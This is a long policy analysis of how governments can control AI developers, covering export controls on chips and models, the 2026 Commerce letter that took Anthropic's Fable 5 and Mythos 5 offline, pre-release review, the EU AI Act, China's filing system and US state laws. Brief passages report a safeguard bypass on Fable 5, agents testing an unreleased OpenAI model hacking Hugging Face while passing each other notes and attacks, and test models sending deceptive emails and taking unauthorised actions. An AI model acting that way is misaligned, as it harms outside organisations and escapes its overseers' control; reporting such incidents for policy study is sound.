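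A golden share in an AI developer could let a state veto moving weights abroad, publishing them or selling the company. It would work best for a few visible decisions that a board has to approve. Granite City was an easy case because a steelworks can't close secretly. A developer changes its training data and fine-tunes its models constantly, so a state with only a veto would need information rights and technical staff to know when to use it. The developer would also need a reason to issue the share. Nippon Steel needed permission to complete its purchase, but a developer that isn't asking for approval or money has little reason to agree.

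The 2026 proposals for AI companies were mostly about money. South Korea's planned equity investment would pay largely for chips. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American a share in the growth from AI, partly by investing in AI companies. Dividends from such a fund would carry no right to inspect a model or delay its release. The US government would have to negotiate those powers separately, as it did with US Steel.

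## Export controls on chips, weights and access to models

Export controls let a government restrict a company without having a contract with it or owning its shares. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president the power to impose these controls, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations. Since 2022, BIS has used the regulations to decide which foreign buyers can have advanced AI chips. In June 2026, the department applied them to two AI models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

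### How an export control works

The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design files for a chip. BIS publishes a list of controlled items and the destinations for which each needs a licence. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the customer or intended use raises concerns, for example if the item might go to a foreign military intelligence agency.

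A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. It may decide case by case or presume denial, which the applicant needs a very strong argument to overcome. A licence can carry conditions. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

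US export controls still apply to an item after it is sold. A dealer in Singapore needs a US licence to send an advanced Nvidia chip to China, even if the dealer bought the chip second-hand and never agreed to any terms. A data holder's contract with a model's developer, however, does not bind a company that buys the model from that developer.

Sharing technology inside the United States can count as an export. If a chip designer in California gives controlled design files to an Indian colleague who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India. The rule applies only if there is a "release", meaning that the colleague actually receives the technology or source code.

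BIS usually changes its licensing requirements by publishing a rule, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that certain exports now need a licence, with immediate effect. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company said it expected to lose about $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

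### Conditions on chips sold to China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would deny licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. A chip qualifies for this review if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance is below 21,000. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, the same as the H100's, while that of Nvidia's newer B200 is about 36,000, which is above the limit.

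To get case-by-case review, an exporter must accept several conditions:

- The sale must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity needed for their chips.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must have adequate physical security, check its own customers' identities and prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.
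- An independent US laboratory must test chips from every shipment to confirm their performance.

The exporter must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. The data centre must limit the computing power it rents out for both training and serving models.

Apart from existing bans on military and other prohibited uses, these conditions govern access to the chips, not the models trained on them. A Chinese developer with a licence could train a frontier model and publish its weights. About 80,000 H200s, running for six months at 40% of their peak speed, could match the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's training run. The volume cap would allow that many once US customers had bought 160,000.

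BIS can still refuse any application, but its leadership has apparently been keen to approve exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China anyway in November 2026. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that national security was changing Nvidia's market.

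### Subsidiaries, the Gulf and South-East Asia

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

For about a year, companies were unsure whether the subsidiaries needed licences. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it was dropping a worldwide licensing rule, and it was unclear which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a 2023 requirement still covered subsidiaries wherever they were (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). By then, Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may already have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, according to a Reuters report cited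 by Quartz (2026).

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the group that contains the Gulf states. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would divert chips elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to Morrison Foerster, buyers headquartered in the United States can be exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

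Gulf buyers have obtained large numbers of chips under individual licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in full. If the figure refers to single processors about as fast as a B200, either company could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in roughly six months. These companies therefore need the licences to train a frontier model, unless they rent chips elsewhere.

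| Buyer | Chips | US position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China | H200 class or weaker | Case-by-case review, with the conditions above |
| Company in China | Blackwell class | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | All controlled AI chips | Presumption of denial |
| Company in a Gulf state | All controlled AI chips | Licence required |
| Company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | All controlled AI chips | Licence required, with an exemption for qualifying US-owned buyers |
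| Overseas data centre renting significant compute to Chinese companies | All controlled AI chips | Licence required |

### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Some individual cases are better documented. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

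A much larger case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. Johnson cites reports that it made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), House Democrats have asked for records of the government's investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it. PBS News reports that Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned less than two weeks later, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

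BIS has had limited means to investigate. It asked Congress in 2026 to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. S&P Global (2026), citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that BIS had by then added no organisation to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

The Chip Security Act would make it easier to find diverted chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department could choose location checks, which some existing chips can support, or periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. The point is sound,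 and nuclear inspectors already work this way.

In early December, Congress was close to passing the act as part of its annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so BIS could no longer approve them even with strict conditions. The other, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) confirmed on 9 December that the bill put before Congress used language from all three measures.

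### The Remote Access Security Act

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one through a cloud service. US law does not generally treat cloud computing as an export, because the customer receives the results of a computation, not the chip. The November rule indirectly restricts some of this business by requiring a licence to export chips that an overseas data centre would rent out. It does not appear to apply when a Chinese company rents chips inside the United States, because those chips are never exported.

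The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself. It would cover a foreign person who uses a US-controlled item over a network from another location (Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026)). BIS would still have to write rules saying which items, users and purposes need a licence. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026)), but the Senate had still not voted on it at the end of July. The bill was not one of the three measures cleared for the defence bill in December.

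The House and Senate texts also differ in how they might apply to AI models. The House version refers to controlled items in general, so BIS might be able to apply it to hosted models if it had already made those models controlled items. The Senate version relies on a definition of cloud infrastructure services that IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes as too narrow. A customer who sends questions to Claude might fall outside that definition because they are buying answers rather than infrastructure.

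### The short-lived control on weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips. It required a licence to export them anywhere in the world and limited how many each country could buy. It also put model weights on the control list for the first time. A developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model had taken at least 10^26 FLOP to train.

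The rule did not cover open-weight models, because the regulations generally exclude information that anyone can obtain. It also did not cover hosted access. A company in India could have used a US model over the internet, but the developer would have needed permission to install a copy in an Indian data centre.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it "stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it. The control on weights was therefore never tested. It would probably have relied heavily on developers' cooperation, since customs officers cannot see a file leaving over the internet. Developers of closed models seem likely to cooperate, because they already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights.

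### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities as the company's restricted model, Mythos 5, but more safeguards against misuse. A researcher at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the government (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and compute providers.

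The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method let people operate a "cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as narrow, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

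At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign person access to one. The restriction on access covered foreign users living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not describe the specific security concern.

US citizens were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. The company argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, no frontier developer could release anything new.

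On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access this way, but Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access.

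Anthropic announced at the same time that it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and assign research teams to work on the government's concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard bypasses and a shared plan for responding to them.

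The undertakings do not appear to be licence conditions, since Anthropic no longer needed a licence. If the company broke them, the government would probably have to send another letter or apply some other pressure. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could shut down its best products whenever it liked.

Kessler told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and that the law did not require them to. He denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said officials had assessed the model's risks. S&P Global reports that he also gave other developers a fairly clear warning that if they did not follow the voluntary review process in Executive Order 14409, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

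### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision fits the letter neatly. The military intelligence rule concerns specified countries, while the letter covered every foreign person, including a Canadian using Fable 5 to draft a contract. The other provision concerns emerging technologies, and the act requires the department to follow an interagency and public notice process before it controls one. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of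 the House, two from each party, asked the department whether it had followed that process.

The government would also have to show that the model is an item it can control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had never before treated a whole model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the legal definition, technology must be needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

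The harder problem is whether using a model remotely counts as a "release" of technology. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the weights, architecture or code. BIS has stated that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology stays hidden. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control when the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

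Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to reply that distillation changes the legal position, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison helps Anthropic but is not exact, because the regulations explicitly exclude object code and have no such exclusion for a model's answers. Distillation from millions of exchanges is also more than a theoretical possibility.

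Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a better argument for the government. Some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool already subject to export control. The user receives the answer, so it has clearly been released. But this argument would most naturally justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, which the two sides disputed.

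The letter had a stronger legal basis for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. Rozenshtein warns that this restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was public and therefore outside the regulations, which exclude widely distributed software. The Harvard essay considers this plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic can hardly claim to have distributed it to them.

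No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it argued that the letter exceeded the government's legal powers, but it dropped the case in July, after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). A future challenger would have to show that the government had exceeded its statutory powers or breached the Constitution, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

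### Compared with terms on data and compute

A data holder would have struggled to do what Lutnick did in one evening. Both models were finished by June 2026, so withholding more data would have changed nothing, and a claim that Anthropic had broken a licence could have taken years. A compute provider could also have acted in one evening by stopping the machines, but only if its contract gave it the right to, and Anthropic uses several providers.

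A contract at least tells the developer what it must do, but the letter did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule or set a standard the company could meet to get its models back. The four House members asked for such a standard. Without one, a developer cannot easily prepare for an export control, and officials can use the control to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense led some observers to suspect such punishment, although the department's swift reversal suggests that it also wanted a settlement.

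Export controls also give less control over training inside the United States than data or compute terms do. An American developer with American staff can train a dangerous model in Texas and use it internally without exporting anything. A cloud provider could stop that training run, and a data holder could withhold the records it needs. BIS can pressure a developer mainly through its foreign staff and customers.

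Foreign developers are much more exposed to export controls than US developers, because they need US-controlled chips before they can start training. A chip licence could in principle include terms on the training itself, such as a duty to test a model or keep its weights private. The conditions published for China do not include such terms. If they did, BIS would find it as hard as any compute provider does to see what the chips were being used for, and it would also have to inspect a data centre in another country.

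The shutdown of June 2026 may also be hard to repeat. American users lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could obey a similar letter and keep serving the United States. That would protect American businesses from sudden interruptions but leave the government with much less control over how the model was used at home. Verification would also require millions of people to prove their citizenship or residence to use a chatbot.

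## Licensing and government review before release

The export control letter of June 2026 reached Anthropic after customers had started using Fable 5, so it disrupted their work as well as Anthropic's business. A government that reviews a model before release can avoid such disruption, but it has less evidence of how people will use the model. The power a review gives officials depends on what the developer may do while waiting for an answer.

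Licensing bars a developer from releasing a model until officials approve it. Notification requires the developer to tell the government about the model but not to get approval. Voluntary review lets the developer choose whether to show officials the model. Some systems combine these approaches. In the United States, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, but they can then complete the deal unless officials persuade a court to stop it.

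Each kind of review can apply at any of three stages.

| Stage | What a review could prevent | Rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A dangerous capability being developed at all | EU notification; a proposed US power to block risky training |
| Internal use | Harm from a model that only the developer's staff and software agents use | California's reports on internal use |
| Release | Misuse by customers; uncontrolled copying of published weights | China's filing system; the voluntary US review |

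Most rules apply at release, too late to prevent some of the harms that worried governments in 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving one another notes and sharing partial attacks. A licence needed only for release would not have applied to that model.

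### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order, which had made developers notify the government of large training runs. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a formal role for the government in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an order that took roughly that approach, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

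Executive Order 14409 required several agencies to design a review process within 60 days. The National Security Agency (NSA) would test models' hacking abilities on a classified benchmark, and its director would decide which counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. They would also work with officials to select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early and could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

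The 30 days come before release to those partners, not to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no time limit on the partners' exclusive access, which could in theory last indefinitely. The order also does not define a trusted partner. A company not chosen as a partner could not sue under the order, because it creates no enforceable rights.

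Section 3(c) says the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one anyway without authority from an existing or new statute, and the order relies on no particular statute.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review will leave gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might never qualify.

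### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before the agencies had finished designing the process. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to stage the release. It did not expect the government to approve each early customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

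Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI made the model available to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, described the limited preview as a short-term step taken at the government's request. The company objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer networks, and should not become the long-term default.

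The public launch followed on 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days. The commercial cost of that delay is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but it could be larger for a start-up with a single product. The benefit is harder to judge. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest version, could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published a list of weaknesses that the partners fixed during the restriction.

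### Approved partners and the unpublished framework

Until then, developers had chosen their own early users. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected cybersecurity partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that a new government programme, Gold Eagle, had taken over this choice. Under the programme, companies would need Washington's approval before including a partner in a launch.

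The White House denied this. Quartz (2026) quotes an official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" and that any contact with the government was voluntary. CNBC relied on unnamed sources for its account of Gold Eagle, but the approved list for GPT-5.6 is well documented, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shared the names with the government. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that by September companies were eager to get onto the list but did not know how to qualify.

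The agencies completed the review framework in early August, and the administration decided not to publish it. Officials discussed it at the White House on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Fortune (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted edits to a draft in late July. The text was still secret in mid-October. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the public did not know which models it covers, among other things.

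The framework is known only through people who were briefed on it. Nolan's sources say that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, although it does not clearly define either term. Developers submit a model shortly before launch, and a group of officials reviews it for up to 30 days. The model stays in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access. If that is right, the framework also restricts internal use during the review.

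Strict security during testing is sensible. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave two of them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. This seems backwards, because review before release is most valuable for those models. A government can still restrict a hosted model after launch, but it can't recall published weights. The administration may have had practical reasons for the omission, since the open-weight models that most worry US officials come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test. But under the same omission, an American developer could publish a comparable model without any review.

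### Whether this is licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now decides what standard a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a licensing regime in late June, and said that even the administration did not know what a developer had to do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

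The White House has a point legally, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any published rule. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's two newest models offline two weeks earlier, and in July the head of its export control bureau told Congress that the bureau had tools to use against developers that skipped the voluntary review. A company about to launch its most important product would be reluctant to risk their use. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which suggests that OpenAI had been waiting for approval.

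For GPT-5.6, the review worked much like a licence, enforced by the threat that the government would use a different power. There is less evidence that a permanent licensing system exists. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but Forlini reports no restriction on the model's launch. No developer is known to have refused a request, so the consequences of refusing are unclear.

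An informal system can be harder to challenge than a formal one. A developer that is refused a licence can challenge the decision in court. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request, so it had no order to appeal, and it might need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign.

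The companies promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other people's systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator that does the same.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

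These promises cover more of a model's life than the 30-day review does, since monitoring is supposed to start during training, but they give the government no power to approve or stop anything. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only a start.

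The accord had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what they agreed.

| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A safety-monitoring team of its own staff; a contract with an outside auditor; a public timetable for introducing technical controls |
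| January 2027 | Basic company standards for the controls; if possible, a first compliance review by independent board members |

The companies set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could keep all of these promises with an auditor that had not yet examined a model. The accord also specifies no penalty for missing a deadline. If a company advertised controls it did not have, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat this as deception, depending on what the company had told customers. Otherwise, the pressure to comply comes from publicity and the government's other powers. Emil Michael, who wrote the defence department's memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord.

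### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU does not license general-purpose models, but under its AI Act the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The White House lacks this power under its own order.

Its involvement can start before training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would know from its plans, before training starts, that the model will pass the threshold. The developer then has to test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it does not have to wait for permission.

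Many developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to sending the Commission a safety report before they put a model on the market. Signing makes it easier to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show that it complies in other ways.

If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents and then evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one faces the fines described earlier. Before making a request, the Commission can open talks with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offers. The developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

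The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have ordered any model off the market by early December, which is not surprising because many steps come before such an order and only four months had passed. Developers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. Withdrawing a hosted model would end access to it, at least for users in the EU, but would not remove existing copies of a model whose weights had been published.

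### China's filing system

China comes closest to licensing models at release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms for any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any general chatbot. Regulators call this "filing", but they examine the service before accepting it, and a company that launches without completing the process risks suspension of the service. By the end of March 2025, regulators had accepted 346 services at national level.

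A 2024 technical standard describes what the assessment involves. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions on subjects including politics, discrimination and trade secrets. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The standard also says that developers should not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

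These tests focus more on what a model tells the public than on whether it could help someone attack a power grid, and many of the forbidden answers are political. They show that a government can run an approval system for hundreds of services without stopping its developers from competing near the frontier, but also that such a system can easily serve censorship.

The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use that offers no service to the public in mainland China. It is less clear how they apply to a developer that only publishes weights. China amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to call for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but the amendment did not turn the filing system into a licence for training.

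### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, which few other laws cover. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

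California cannot refuse permission for a release. A developer that decided its new model was dangerous and launched it anyway would not necessarily break the law if it followed its own framework and reported honestly. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how strict the company's framework is.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Even under the ban, developers would have judged the risk first and the state would have acted afterwards.

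Illinois passed a comparable law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find a company ignoring its own framework, which a regulator reading published reports might easily miss.

### Which models the rules cover

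The EU and the US states use training compute to decide which models are subject to extra requirements. China decides based on the service, and the White House uses its classified benchmark.

| Regime | Which models or developers | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, presumed to pose a systemic risk | Not through an approval requirement; they can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
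| China's filing system | Public services that could influence opinion | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties fall on developers with annual revenue over $500 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 FLOP from developers with annual revenue over $500 million | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models that the NSA designates for their hacking ability | Not under the order |

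The difference between the two compute thresholds matters less than it appears to. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in

log(10) / log(5) ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model is above the EU's threshold but below California's, and Grok 4 exceeds both. The largest K2-Horizon model is below both, so a public university could publish its weights without any of the extra duties that apply above those thresholds.

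A compute threshold is easy to check in advance but is a poor indicator of what a model can do. A capability test measures the risk more directly, but officials can run it only after much of the training is finished. If the test is classified, a developer also cannot work out for itself whether its next model will be covered. Governments could use compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide what happens next.

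### Bills and proposals for a stronger system

Most of the proposals in Congress would define the executive branch's powers more clearly and place more limits on them. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants any restriction to be disclosed and open to challenge in court, and suggests that Congress might be able to override it. The center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

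The Frontier Act has support from both parties and would put oversight under civilian leadership. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, said AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", where the NSA's classified benchmark now is. Trahan had also worked with Representative Jay Obernolte on the draft Great American AI Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, that draft would set requirements for transparency, assessment and security testing.

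Developers have also made proposals. In June, OpenAI published a plan to base federal rules on recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026). Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

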